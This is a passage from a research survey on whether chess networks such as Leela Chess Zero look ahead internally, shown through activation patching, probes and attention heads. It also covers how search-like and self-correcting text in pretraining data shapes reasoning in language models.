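Litman tested the head, which had looked like a fork detector, on other kinds of moves for *Fork Around and Find Out Part 3* (2026), and now calls it a "knight move auditor". The head raises the scores of good knight moves, especially those that create a real threat, and lowers the scores of bad ones. Removing it affected knight moves that fork nothing but hardly affected forks by pawns, even though the tactic is the same. Apart from king-and-queen forks, its largest effect is to suppress pointless knight moves that attack nothing.

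The head seems to score a move by what the knight would attack after it lands, which is closer to amortized evaluation than to look-ahead. The tests don't show the network using the opponent's reply or the capture that follows. The posts cover only one small network, but they show how easily a researcher studying a single tactic can mistake a general preference for a specific calculation.

In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, Litman reports that a somewhat larger Maia-3 uses later layers more at higher ratings, which could mean that it looks further ahead. If the later layers were extending a line of play, the shift should be largest for longer mates and for sacrifices, which often pay off only several moves later. As the rating input rises from 700 to 2500, the heads that matter for the first move of a forced mate shift deeper than those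 for the network's next-best move in the same position, by 0.15 layers for mate in one, 0.10 for mate in two and 0.12 for mate in three. These differences are within the margin of error. For sacrifices, the extra shift is indistinguishable from zero.

### Language models that learned chess from the web

General language models also train on game records, which are mixed in with other text from the web. The best-known case is OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct. In the ChessBench experiments, it was rated 1755 against bots on Lichess and solved 66.5 percent of the puzzles, more than AlphaZero's policy network. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* gives a similar rating of about 1700 and stresses that the model writes only the move, without any reasoning.

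OpenAI hasn't published the training data, so explanations of this strength are partly guesswork. The simplest is that the data contained a great many games. Karvonen's experiment shows that the text of games is enough to teach legal and fairly sensible play, and a much larger model trained on more games could play better. Averaging out players' errors would help too, especially if the model picks its most probable move.

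The form of the prompt may also matter. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct continues a given text, so it can continue a game record like those in its training data, whereas a chat model has also been trained to answer in conversation. Karvonen's results with random openings, and those of Jiao and colleagues with low ratings, make it plausible that other language models can play better chess than they usually do. None of these explanations requires look-ahead or rules it out.

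More recent models can write out their reasoning before they move. In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) estimated the ratings of two such models in October 2026. They also tested their own model, QUEEN, which writes an explanation of the position before giving its move.

| Player | Rating | Basis of the rating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct | 1755 | Games against Lichess bots |
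| GPT-5.6-Sol | 2071 | Estimated Lichess blitz rating |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 2201 | Estimated Lichess blitz rating |
| QUEEN | 2697 | Estimated Lichess blitz rating |
| Median grandmaster | 2730 | Lichess blitz rating |

The newer general models are clearly stronger, but the table doesn't show how much of the gain comes from written reasoning. They were also trained differently from the older model, and their ratings come from different games. To isolate the effect of written reasoning, the same model would have to play the same opponents with and without it.

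QUEEN's rating is weak evidence of what a language model can learn from game records, because QUEEN combines a small language model with a Leela network that already plays at a near-superhuman level without search. Bhaskar and colleagues trained the language model to read Leela's activations. They then had it analyse the positions after its candidate moves, combine those analyses into a better explanation, and learn to produce that explanation directly. Seven rounds of this raised its rating from 1782 to 2697. This is again distillation, and the training target is the result of a small search carried out in words.

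*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compared ten language models available in February 2026, with 40 games between each pair. Each model received the position and the moves so far, but no list of legal moves, and lost if it failed four times to give a legal move. Gemini 3 Pro Preview came first with 1325 points, followed by Gemini 3 Flash Preview with 1297, o3 with 1009 and GPT-5.2 with 933. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 236. The weakest model's score is set to zero, so these scores are not comparable with human ratings.

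Several of the leading models of the time were among the weaker players, so general ability evidently doesn't translate directly into chess strength. Stockfish's evaluations show the models roughly level in the opening, with the gaps between them growing in the middlegame. This fits learning from game records, where the same openings recur many times but a model has to judge later positions itself. Those judgements could come from written reasoning, look-ahead in the activations or a better learned estimate, and the game results don't show which.

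## Looking inside a chess network for look-ahead

A chess network could choose its moves by working through lines of play internally or by judging positions very well, and its rating and puzzle scores don't distinguish between the two. Researchers have therefore examined the activations of Leela Chess Zero's policy network, which plays strongly even without search. They found information about future moves there and showed that the network's choice of move depends on it. Researchers still disagree about whether this counts as looking ahead.

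### What Leela learns to predict

Leela's training games come from self-play, with MCTS choosing every move. As *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* explains, each round of the search goes down the tree by picking, in each position, the move *a* with the highest value of

$$Q_a+c\,P_a\,\frac{\sqrt{n}}{1+n_a}.$$

$P_a$ is the move's probability according to the policy network, $n_a$ is the number of times the search has tried it, $Q_a$ is the average result of those tries, $n$ is the total number of tries across all moves in the position, and *c* sets the balance between the two terms. At first, the search tries a move mainly because the policy network favours it. It keeps trying the move only if the results are good.

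When the search ends, each move's share of the visits becomes the policy network's training target. If 600 of 800 visits went to a knight sacrifice, the network is trained to give the sacrifice a probability of 75 percent. The labels contain the outcome of the search but none of the lines it explored. Some moves look terrible but get most of the visits because of what happens two moves later, and the policy network has to predict this from the board alone. Look-ahead would help with that, but so would learning to recognize the kinds of positions where sacrifices tend to work.

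The version that Jenner and colleagues studied has 15 layers with 24 attention heads each. It treats each of the 64 squares as a token, and every square can attend to every other. Each square's input includes a list of the squares that some piece could reach from it in one move, so the network doesn't have to learn the geometry of the board from scratch. A move's score depends only on the final activations at two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one where it lands. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network might also store future moves at the squares those moves involve, so they looked there.

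### Choosing the puzzles

Many chess puzzles are poor tests of look-ahead because a good player recognizes the solution at once. The researchers started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move and a known best line of at least three moves. A "move" here is a single turn by one side, so the third move is the player's second.

They removed the easy puzzles by dropping any in which a tiny version of Leela, with 390,000 parameters, gave any of the player's moves in the best line a probability above 10 percent. They kept only puzzles where the full network gave each of those moves at least 50 percent. The opponent's reply also had to be fairly obvious to the tiny network, because otherwise nothing could reliably predict the third move. About 22,500 puzzles remained, or 2.5 percent.

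Jenner and colleagues studied only puzzles that Leela solved because, when Leela fails, it may be following any of many wrong lines, and they would not have known which one to look for.

The filter also skewed the sample toward puzzles in which the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because the player has sacrificed a piece and the opponent captures it. These made up 83 percent of the filtered puzzles, compared with 47 percent of the unfiltered ones. All the main effects were weaker in puzzles without this pattern.

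### A knight sacrifice, square by square

In one of these puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, checking the king on h8. Black's only reply is to take the knight with the pawn on h7. This opens the file in front of the king, and White's rook moves from d4 to h4 with checkmate. Without the rook move, White has lost a knight.

Jenner and colleagues wanted to find out which squares hold the information behind Leela's choice. They searched for small changes to the board that would make Leela less likely to choose the winning move while barely affecting the tiny network, and used one at h6, between the rook's landing square and the king. They then ran Leela on both boards and copied activations from the altered run into the original, one square and one layer at a time.

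In an early layer, copying h6 had the largest effect, as expected, since that is where the boards differ. In the middle layers, the most important square was h4, where the rook will land two moves later. In the late layers, it was g6, where the knight lands.

The same sequence appeared on average across the whole dataset. The researchers measured each effect as a drop in the log odds of the correct move, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is its probability. At layer 10, copying the third move's landing square lowered the log odds by 1.88, enough to take a move from 50 percent to 13 percent. As a demanding baseline, they used the most influential of the 61 other squares in each puzzle, leaving out the altered square and the first move's landing square. The average drop for those was 0.55, enough to take a move from 50 percent to about 37 percent.

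The square of the opponent's reply had no comparable effect. The researchers suggest this may be because damaging the network's information about the opponent's best reply doesn't make the first move look any worse. Without that information, Leela might even rate a sacrifice more highly.

### How the information reaches the first move

The information on h4 has to get to g6 before it can affect the score of the knight move. Jenner and colleagues patched every attention head in turn, and head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had a much larger average effect than the rest. It often moves information from the third move's landing square to the first move's landing square.

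A head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 attention weights in each position, one for every pair of squares. In 29.8 percent of the puzzles, the largest weight in L12H12 was the one linking these two squares. Setting that weight to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10 percent of puzzles. Zeroing the other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect. But when the opponent's reply landed on a different square from the first move, zeroing the other weights did more damage than zeroing that one. The head's look-ahead role may therefore be limited mostly to sacrifices.

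Information also has to flow in the other direction, since the rook move is only worth considering if it achieves something. The researchers identified 78 heads whose attention follows the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. If the third move is a rook move, the rook heads could be used to work out what the rook would attack from its new square. In puzzles with best lines longer than three moves, the researchers blocked information leaving the third move's landing square, but only in the heads for the type of piece that moves there. This lowered the log odds of the correct move by at least 1.5 in 60 percent of cases. Blocking the information in heads for other pieces had little effect.

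Finally, they trained a probe to predict the third move's landing square. It has the same form as the attention calculation in L12H12. If $h_y$ is the activation at square *y* and $t_1$ is the first move's landing square, the probe scores each candidate *y* by

$$h_y^{\top}U^{\top}V\,h_{t_1},$$

where *U* and *V* are learned matrices, and turns the scores into probabilities. It was right 92 percent of the time after layer 12, compared with 15 percent on a randomly initialized network. The 92 percent applies to puzzles with a forced line that Leela plays correctly. It does not mean that anyone can read Leela's plans in an ordinary game.

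The paper limits its claims. The experiments follow only one line of play and cover positions chosen to make look-ahead likely. In the discussion of the blog post, Jenner added that the mechanisms seem much less common in random positions. Much of Leela's strength comes from good decisions in those ordinary positions. The paper also doesn't explain how the network selects which future move to represent on h4. Researchers could reconstruct path-merging almost completely in the small graph-searching networks, but nobody has a comparable account of Leela.

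### Further ahead and along two lines

Cruz extended the experiments to the fifth and seventh moves and sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square. In the pattern 112, the first two moves land on one square and the third on another, as in the knight sacrifice. In 123, all three squares are different. L12H12 was the most important head for 112 and much less important for the other three-move patterns.

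The fifth move's square affected the choice of first move in most groups of longer puzzles, but the size of the effect varied widely. It was strong for 11223, where both of the opponent's moves capture the piece the player has just moved, and the player then moves to a different square. It was almost absent for 11233, where the player's fifth move captures the piece the opponent has just moved. The behavior of attention head L12H12 also varied across these groups in the same way, and in 11223 it carried information directly from the fifth move's square to the first move's.

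Cruz concludes that the network applies similar mechanisms to moves 1 to 3 and moves 3 to 5. A network that stored a separate pattern for each combination wouldn't need to reuse a head in this way. But a general look-ahead procedure shouldn't depend so heavily on whether two moves share a square, or use different heads for checkmates and other wins. In this network, L12H12 matters more when the line ends in mate, and a neighbouring head, L12H17, matters more when it doesn't. One five-move pattern also didn't fit Cruz's rule.

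The evidence that Leela looks seven moves ahead is weaker than the evidence for the fifth move, which is reasonably good. Patching the seventh move's square had a small effect, and the probe did only slightly better on Leela than on a random network. Cruz also had to relax the difficulty filter to collect 2,200 puzzles of this length. The seventh move seems to be at or beyond the limit of Leela's look-ahead.

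Cruz's other experiment bears on whether Leela searches. Cruz looked for puzzles in which Leela gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30 percent and predicted with high confidence how play would continue after either one. The two lines had to use different squares. Out of about four million puzzles, 609 qualified, and the groups in the published results range from 36 to 111 puzzles.

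Damaging the information on the square of the third move in either of the two lines often made Leela more likely to start the other. L12H12 seemed to handle the lines separately, carrying information from each third move to the first move of the same line.

If this holds up, Leela is doing something close to a very narrow search. It scores each first move partly by what follows, and the output layer then compares the scores. The comparison takes no special machinery, because the probabilities must add up to one, so lowering B's probability raises A's. The important result is that a later move in B affects B's score at all. The groups were small and the effects varied between them, so this evidence of search is only suggestive, and much weaker than the evidence for look-ahead along one line. Cruz also says that the experiments cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

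### Are these just patterns several moves long?

The commenter on Jenner's post who rejected the look-ahead interpretation used the knight sacrifice to explain why. A network could learn that a knight move to g6 is often good when the king is on h8, the king cannot escape to g8, and a rook can reach the h-file. At first, the network would sometimes recommend the move in positions where it fails. With more training, it would learn exceptions, such as when a black bishop on d2 can drop back to h6 and block the mate, or when a black knight on g2 guards h4.

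Such a network would still pass Jenner's patching test. But given an exception that never appeared in training, it would rely on the pattern and play the sacrifice anyway. A network that followed the line would detect that the bishop blocks the rook, because it could apply what it had learned about bishops to the position after the rook move.

Jenner answered with examples from the spectrum between the two. A network might learn that a bishop can block a rook's mate on h4 and apply this only to h4, to the whole h-file, to rook mates anywhere, or to attacks on a queen as well. Jenner placed Leela somewhere in the middle, mainly because of the attention head results.

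The commenter later tried to answer the question from Leela's outputs, which include an estimate of its chances of winning. That estimate should be high if Leela plays the first move of a forced mate because it has followed the line to the end, but could be low if Leela plays the move because it looks right.

The test positions came from a German collection of composed chess problems, which don't look like positions from real games. The commenter removed problems with invented rules, checked the solutions with Stockfish and kept only problems with a single winning move. This left 1,895 problems, of which 1,274 were forced mates in fewer than ten moves. Leela chose the right first move in slightly more than half of the 1,895.

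Leela solved long mates more often than short ones, though a system that calculates should find long ones harder. Its estimated chance of winning was about 40 percent on the mates it solved, whatever their length, and about 30 percent on those it missed. Even on solved problems, the estimate fell to nearly zero when White was far behind in material. The commenter concluded that deliberate calculation could not account for a substantial part of Leela's skill, but accepted that some look-ahead might occasionally contribute.

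The results make it unlikely that Leela reliably calculates these mates to the end. Comparing problems by length is less informative, because composers choose surprising first moves, and the commenter suspected they do this especially in short problems. The first move can also be easy to guess even when the problem is very hard to calculate.

Jenner replied that the problems were probably so difficult that Leela often found the first move by luck, without recognizing why it worked. The original study had used the tiny network to exclude such cases. Jenner predicted that on the composed problems the patching effects would be smaller, the tiny network would give many of the solutions a reasonable probability, Leela would be less confident, and it would often go wrong later in a line it had started correctly. The commenter had considered using a weaker network as a filter but expected people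 to object that this selects problems that are hard for transformers in general.

The exchange ended without a test of these predictions, though by then the two held similar views. Jenner thought it quite plausible that look-ahead contributes only a small part of Leela's strength and that most of Leela's parameters store knowledge and patterns, but did not accept that the composed problems ruled out a larger role.

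### Solutions that disappear in the last layers

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Elias Sandmann, Sebastian Lapuschkin and Wojciech Samek switched off all of Leela's layers after a certain point and converted the activations into move probabilities as usual. In a tournament between these shortened networks, ratings rose slowly from 993 at layer 5 to 1082 at layer 10, then sharply to 1670 at layer 13 and 2268 for the full network. The sharp improvement begins at about the depth where L12H12 carries information back to the first move, although other changes in the same layers could also explain it.

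One of their examples repeats the knight sacrifice with the colours reversed. Black gives up a knight on g3, White's pawn captures it, and the rook mates on h6. At layer 9, the network's first choice is a queen check that loses the queen (49 percent). At layer 12, its first choice is the rook move to h6 (52 percent), the last move of the solution played too early. The full network gives the sacrifice 87.5 percent.

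In other puzzles, the right move ranked first in a middle layer, but another move ranked above it by the end. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. Using nearly the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 of them, along with 23,601 that the network solved. In 87.3 percent of the forgotten puzzles, the solution involves a sacrifice. In 68.3 percent, the network chooses a quiet move instead.

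They repeated Jenner's experiments on the forgotten puzzles and got similar results. The third move's landing square again had an unusually large effect, and a probe identified it up to 79 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent for solved puzzles. By their criterion, look-ahead was present in 85.9 percent of the forgotten puzzles they could test with patching. They conclude that look-ahead works normally and something else overrides it.

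That does not mean look-ahead produced the correct answer in the middle layers. To test this, the researchers selected 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the right move still ranked first just before the final layer. Setting the key weight in L12H12 to zero removed the right move from first place in 29.9 percent of them. Setting the matching weight in another head, L13H3, to zero as well raised this to 44.4 percent. Removing each head's strongest other weight instead displaced the right move in 7.5 percent. These figures are lower bounds, since the information may travel by other routes. Still, the right move stayed first without either key weight in more than half the puzzles, so a simpler preference for checks and captures may have been enough to find it.

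### Steering the network towards riskier moves

To find out what overrules the solution, Sandmann and colleagues measured what kinds of moves each layer favours. Older versions of Stockfish break their evaluation into parts such as king safety and threats. For each part *c*, the researchers calculated the average change a layer's moves would produce,

$$\Delta c_\ell=\sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\Delta c_m,$$

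where $\pi_\ell(m)$ is the probability that layer $\ell$ gives to move *m*. If a layer splits its probability evenly between a quiet move that improves king safety by 20 points and a sacrifice that worsens it by 60, the average is −20. The late layers gave more weight to protecting their own king and reducing the opponent's threats, and less to attacking.

The researchers then found a direction in the activations that made the network respond less to the opponent's threats, and shifted the activations in that direction at layer 13. This recovered 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles, none of which they had used to choose the setting. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network solved 519 it had previously failed and failed 129 it had previously solved, raising its score from 88.6 to about 92.5 percent. Shifting the activations in random directions had much less effect.

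These results are good evidence that a preference for safe moves keeps Leela from playing many of the solutions. But with the same push, Leela also solved 34.4 percent of the puzzles in the general set that no layer had solved before, where there was no earlier solution to restore. Tactical puzzles reward checks and sacrifices, so pushing the network toward riskier moves helps even when it hasn't found the answer. This may also explain some of the 71.7 percent.

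The training labels do not explain the forgetting, because Leela's self-play search gave the right move 93.1 percent of the visits on average when run on the forgotten puzzles. Positions like these are probably rare in training, and the network applies to them a preference for safety that usually works well.

### What the value estimates add

In 97.0 percent of the forgotten puzzles, the value network rates the position after the right move above the position after the move that Leela selected. The researchers made the moves on the board before getting these evaluations, so the result does not show that Leela could identify the right move from the puzzle position. The estimates for the puzzle position itself are quite different.

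| Puzzles | Win | Draw | Loss | Win, after the right move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 21.6% | 42.1% | 36.3% | 75.6% |
| Solved | 63.0% | 21.6% | 15.4% | 88.6% |

The row for solved puzzles supports Jenner's reply to the commenter. On puzzles with non-obvious solutions that Leela finds with confidence, its estimated chance of winning is 63 percent, compared with 40 percent on solved mates in the composed problems. The gap between solved and unsolved puzzles is 41 points, compared with about 10 for the composed problems. This support is only indirect because the two studies selected their positions in very different ways, but the results suggest that the composed problems understated how closely Leela's moves and evaluations agree.

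The forgotten puzzles support the commenter's view. Nearly half of them end in checkmate, and the third move can usually be read from the activations, yet the network assigns a higher probability to a loss than to a win. A player who had followed the line to mate would not rate a loss as more likely. The network seems to represent the important future move without computing that the line wins.

Sandmann and colleagues attribute the low estimates to Leela's own move probabilities. If the policy network gives the winning move only 17 percent, the value of the position, averaged over all the moves it might play, should be low. That average is a 23.0 percent chance of winning, close to the direct estimate of 21.6 percent. But the value network learned from games in which MCTS chose the moves, and in these positions MCTS nearly always favours the right move, so accurate estimates for those games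 should be much higher.

Together, the studies make a good case that Leela looks ahead in the limited sense of using a future move to choose the present one, at least in positions with forcing sacrifices. They give much less support to the idea that Leela has a general procedure for playing moves forward and evaluating the result. The mechanism seems to work in many positions, as Jenner argued, but also to depend on familiar tactical features, as the commenter would expect.

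An experiment closer to the commenter's objection would add an unfamiliar defence to a known sacrifice, such as a rare piece that can block the mate, and check whether Leela still plays the sacrifice. The commenter also suggested retraining Leela on helpmates, problems in which both sides cooperate to reach checkmate. A real look-ahead procedure should transfer to them, while stored patterns about good moves would help little. Jenner expected the retraining to go faster than training from scratch, but mostly for reasons closer to pattern recognition, so the result might not do much to distinguish the two explanations.

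### Planning without search labels in Sokoban

The evidence of planning is stronger for the networks that play Sokoban than for Leela. When researchers damaged or removed information in Leela, the right move became less likely. Bush and colleagues also changed the plan they had found in their network and checked whether its behaviour followed the new plan. This is a better test because damage can hurt a pattern detector as well as a planner, but only a planner has a plan to replace. Nobody has yet changed the third move represented inside Leela and shown that its first move changes to match.

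The Sokoban agent that Bush and colleagues studied also learned without search labels. It improved by trial and error from rewards (model-free reinforcement learning), with no planning program to imitate. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* likewise describes planning inside a network that learned Sokoban by reinforcement learning. Networks can therefore learn to plan when planning helps them earn rewards, so Leela's look-ahead need not be copied from MCTS.

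Both Sokoban networks are recurrent, so they apply the same weights repeatedly. If such a network learns to extend a plan by one step, it can reuse that computation to extend the plan further, while each of Leela's 15 layers has its own weights and would have to learn the computation separately. This may be why planning is easier to find in the Sokoban networks, though Sokoban is also much simpler than chess and has no opponent.

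None of this shows how much Leela's search labels contributed. Researchers could find out by training networks of the same design separately on MCTS visit counts, human moves and rewards alone, then repeating the patching and probing on each. Maia-3, which learned from human games and has a design similar to Leela's, would be a convenient place to start.

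## Search-like text on the web and what pretraining takes from it

The chess and Sokoban networks learned from data or rewards made for a single game. General language models train mostly on web text, and few of its authors meant to teach search. In the Stream of Search paper, Gandhi and colleagues argue that most training text records the outcome of a decision but not the process, so models rarely see a mistake followed by a recovery. They offer this as motivation and don't measure it. It fairly describes published proofs and finished programs, whose authors have deleted the failed attempts, but other kinds of text keep some of them.

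### What the web keeps of a search

| Kind of text | What it keeps | What it usually leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Worked solution with a false start | A failed attempt, often with the reason it failed | Options the writer rejected at once |
| Debugging thread | Several proposed fixes and their results | What people tried between posts |
| Annotated chess game | A few alternative lines, with a verdict on each | Most of the lines the annotator examined |
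| Program log | The steps the program printed, errors included | The reasons for those steps |
| Output of a reasoning model | Attempts, checks and changes of direction, in order | Whatever the model computed between tokens |

An annotated game is close to the search trace in the two-move example, because a note such as "A loses to the second reply, so B" includes the comparison between the moves.

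The newest kind of search-like text is the output of reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Developers partly control how much search-like text goes into the pretraining of recent models. For example, the developers of Olmo 3 added reasoning traces to a late stage of its pretraining (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining*).

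### Counting backtracking and checking

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, tried to measure how often search-like behaviour occurs in web text. They used a language model, Qwen-2.5-32B, to count four behaviours in 200,000 documents from OpenWebMath and FineMath, two collections of mathematical web pages: backtracking (giving up an approach that isn't working), verification (checking a result), subgoal setting (splitting a problem into steps) and backward chaining (reasoning from the goal towards the start). Backtracking and verification were infrequent even in these collections. Both could be more or less common in the rest of the web. A debugging thread, for example, may contain more failed attempts than a page of mathematics.

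An easier way to measure self-correction is to count words such as "wait" and "mistake". This can work well on model output. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026), a manual check of 100 matches found 94 real corrections or recalculations. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) uses a similar count only to compare conditions, because nobody had checked it against human labels. On an ordinary web page, "wait" usually has nothing to do with correcting an error, so the method would be much less reliable there.

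Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, counted such words in datasets used to fine-tune models after pretraining. In five ordinary datasets, the median example had none. In two large collections of reasoning-model output, the medians were 30 and 170. The count overstates the number of corrections, because it includes "but" and "however" and reasoning traces are long, but the difference is still large. Tsui attributes it to people's preference for polished answers, which also shapes the model-written answers used to train other models.

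The collection with the median of 170 comes from *OpenThoughts* (2025), a project that builds training data for reasoning models. Of the sources of coding questions it compared, a Stack Exchange forum for programming puzzles gave the best average score. But a language model wrote the answers used in training, so the search in them came from the model, not the web.

### Self-correction during pretraining

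Even so, models learn to correct some errors during pretraining. In *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), researchers at Essential AI tested 40 checkpoints (saved stages of pretraining) of the open model OLMo-2 on six sets of problems. They gave each checkpoint the problems along with reasoning that contained a planted error and led to a wrong answer, then added the word "Wait," and let the model continue. In 231 of the 240 combinations of checkpoint and problem set, the model solved at least one problem.

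The trend with more pretraining is more informative than whether a model solved a single problem. On one set of school mathematics problems, accuracy correlated at 0.84 with the logarithm of pretraining compute. Nearly all of the improvement came from answers in which the model pointed out an error. For correct answers without such a remark, the correlation was about zero. One model with 7 billion parameters had been trained on only 38 billion tokens, about 1 percent of its eventual total, when it wrote "Wait, 42.6 is not a whole number" and started again.

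The models also recovered from some errors without the added word, but less often. They did best when the researchers added "Wait, I made a mistake" instead. Accuracy with "Wait," alone fitted a simple mixture of the other two conditions:

$$a_{\text{wait}}=e\,a_{\text{told}}+(1-e)\,a_{\text{none}}.$$

Here *e* is how often the model explicitly recognizes an error, $a_{\text{told}}$ is its accuracy when told there is a mistake, and $a_{\text{none}}$ is its accuracy without any hint. In a made-up example, a model that recognizes 40 percent of errors, solves 50 percent of problems when told there is a mistake, and solves 10 percent without a hint would score 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 10 = 26 percent. Pretraining raised *e*, but the researchers still decided when the model should stop and reconsider.

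Results were weaker on the models' own mistakes. In 154 of the 240 combinations, the models corrected at least one. This test was especially hard because it used only problems that every checkpoint of the same size had failed. On the same kind of school mathematics, the rate at which models pointed out their own errors rose clearly with pretraining (a correlation of 0.75), but their accuracy rose only weakly (0.32).

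Without a prompt to reconsider, a base model (one that has had only pretraining) may not backtrack at all. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reports a rate of 0.00 for backtracking phrases in a base model's 511 solutions to coding problems, although the model sometimes checked its work. After ten steps of training on reasoning traces, its correct solutions contained such phrases. Ten steps is very little training, so the model had probably learned most of what it needed to backtrack during pretraining.

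Tsui's experiments also suggest that models have an ability they don't normally use. Tsui put the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own answer, and defined the blind spot as

$$1-\frac{\text{accuracy when the error is the model's}}{\text{accuracy when the error is the user's}}.$$

"Self-Correction Bench" measures how often language models fail to correct errors in their own output that they can correct when the same errors come from an outside source. This failure rate averaged 64.5 percent across 14 models without special training for reasoning. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the rate by 89.3 percent. Tsui suspects that the word helps because models learn in pretraining to associate such words with taking a second look at the problem.

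The blind spot may depend on how researchers insert the error. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) reports that Llama 3.3 70B recovered from planted errors about as well as a reasoning model on one mathematics test, but Tsui found a blind spot of 69 percent for the same model on school mathematics. The solutions Tsui gave models carried the error through to a wrong answer, whereas the other study gave them only the beginning of a solution, which may have made the error easier to correct.

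### Preparing a model to learn search

Models that already backtrack and check their work may improve more when later training rewards correct answers. Gandhi and colleagues (2025) trained two base models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, to play Countdown, using 250 steps of reinforcement learning for each. Both started with similarly low scores, but Qwen reached about 60 percent and Llama about 30 percent. Before this training, Qwen already showed all four behaviours more often than Llama. A 70-billion-parameter Llama showed more of them than the small one but still backtracked little.

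To test whether these behaviours caused the difference, the researchers fine-tuned Llama on 1,000 Countdown solutions before reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the solutions, with instructions to use particular behaviours.

| Solutions used to prepare Llama | Result after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| All four behaviours | Matched or exceeded Qwen |
| All four behaviours, but only wrong answers | About the same as with correct solutions |
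| Empty reasoning, or placeholder tokens of the same length | 30 to 35 percent, close to unprepared Llama |

The result for wrong answers is similar to the one for mazes with swapped traces, except that the wrong solutions here were still about the right puzzle. A failed search can contain correct arithmetic and good reasons for abandoning a branch, like the unsuccessful traces in Stream of Search. Reinforcement learning could then favour the searches that ended well. The placeholder tokens gave Llama room for extra computation but no search to imitate, and they barely helped.

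One thousand examples is also very few compared with the 500,000 traces that Stream of Search used to train a network from scratch. Llama's pretraining therefore probably supplied much of what the task required, including basic arithmetic and some ability to try again after a failed attempt.

The researchers then tried to produce the same effect with web text. They sorted OpenWebMath pages into one set with the four behaviours and another with almost none, and used Qwen-2.5-32B to rewrite each page as a question, a train of thought and an answer. They trained Llama on 8.3 million tokens from one set or the other before teaching it Countdown. Although the pages were unrelated to Countdown, Llama matched Qwen-2.5-3B at the game after training on the first set, but it improved little after training on the second.

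But Llama trained on Qwen's rewrites of the pages, not the originals. For the first set only, the researchers told Qwen to include the behaviours in the rewritten thoughts. The rewriting may have made scattered, partial examples of search clearer and more frequent. The experiment is good evidence that general mathematical text can prepare a model in this way, but weaker evidence that the original pages would.

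### Adding reasoning text to pretraining

In *Front-Loading Reasoning*, Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning data on a larger scale. They trained four models with 8 billion parameters, built partly from transformer layers, on a trillion tokens each. Reasoning data made up 20 percent of the tokens for three of the models. The first three columns of scores are for the pretrained models. The last column gives the average score on different, harder tests after all the models had the same fine-tuning on long reasoning traces.

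| Reasoning data in pretraining | Mathematics | Code | Commonsense and reading | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.2 | 40.9 | 75.6 | 29.9 |
| Long reasoning traces | 52.6 | 44.3 | 76.1 | 37.3 |
| Large, varied set of questions and answers | 75.6 | 49.9 | 76.5 | 46.7 |
| Both | 72.4 | 52.6 | 76.8 | 51.0 |

The long traces came from OpenThoughts, the collection with the most correction words in Tsui's count. They helped much less than the varied questions and answers, so most of the benefit of "reasoning data" here did not come from backtracking. Part of the difference may be because the collection had only 1.2 million traces. Filling 200 billion tokens would take about 167,000 tokens per trace, so the model must have seen each one many times. Adding the long traces to the varied data gave about 4 extra points after fine-tuning.

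Mathematics scores improved by up to 28 points, while commonsense and reading scores hardly changed. Akter and colleagues also argue that later training cannot make up for missing reasoning data in pretraining. Doubling the fine-tuning of the model pretrained without such data raised its score only to 34.0, still below the others. However, that fine-tuning probably included fewer reasoning tokens than the 200 billion used to pretrain the other models.

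Huang and colleagues trained a much smaller model, with 150 million parameters, on a mix of web mathematics and worked solutions. The model predicted solutions to school mathematics problems best when worked solutions made up 20 percent of its training. Training only on worked solutions gave far worse results than using none, because the small collection had to be repeated about 36 times. Including worked solutions from the start was better than adding them later. The experiments tested step-by-step solutions in general, so they provide little evidence about text with dead ends.

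*Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports that models first trained on abstract procedural data did better on two commonsense tests after ordinary pretraining. Artificial data can therefore help with tasks that look nothing like it, but neither test measures planning.

### From laboratory traces to web text

Small transformers can learn to search from traces, and the web contains text that resembles traces, so general language models might learn to search in the same way. The amount of such text is the least serious obstacle to this argument. If one page in a thousand described a real attempt, a failure and a recovery, a billion pages would contain a million examples, twice as many as in Stream of Search, though they would make up only a tiny share of the training loss.

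Web text also has no consistent format, whereas laboratory A\* traces all use the same few kinds of line. Mixing correct and swapped traces hurt the maze networks, but Stream of Search mixed twelve strategies successfully, and variety helped in Akter's pretraining experiments. Tsui fine-tuned a Llama model on 5,306 reasoning traces, over 98 percent of them outside mathematics, and the blind spot on problems that were mostly mathematical fell by 76 percent. A habit of correcting errors seems to carry over between subjects and styles. Executing an algorithm exactly, with every cost and coordinate right, probably depends more on a fixed format.

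Coverage of hard cases is a bigger problem. People more often publish problems they solved than ones that defeated them, and problems that need deep search are rare in existing datasets. Traces don't have to cover everything, though. Huang and colleagues trained a small transformer on chains of facts, such as who a person's relative's friend is. The network saw every fact on its own but only some facts inside a chain, and then had to use the missing ones in new chains. A mixture of single facts and chains worked better than either alone. For a simplified network, they derive the best weight on single facts as approximately

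$$\beta=\frac{1}{2-z+\sqrt{z^2-z+1}},\qquad z=L(1-q),$$

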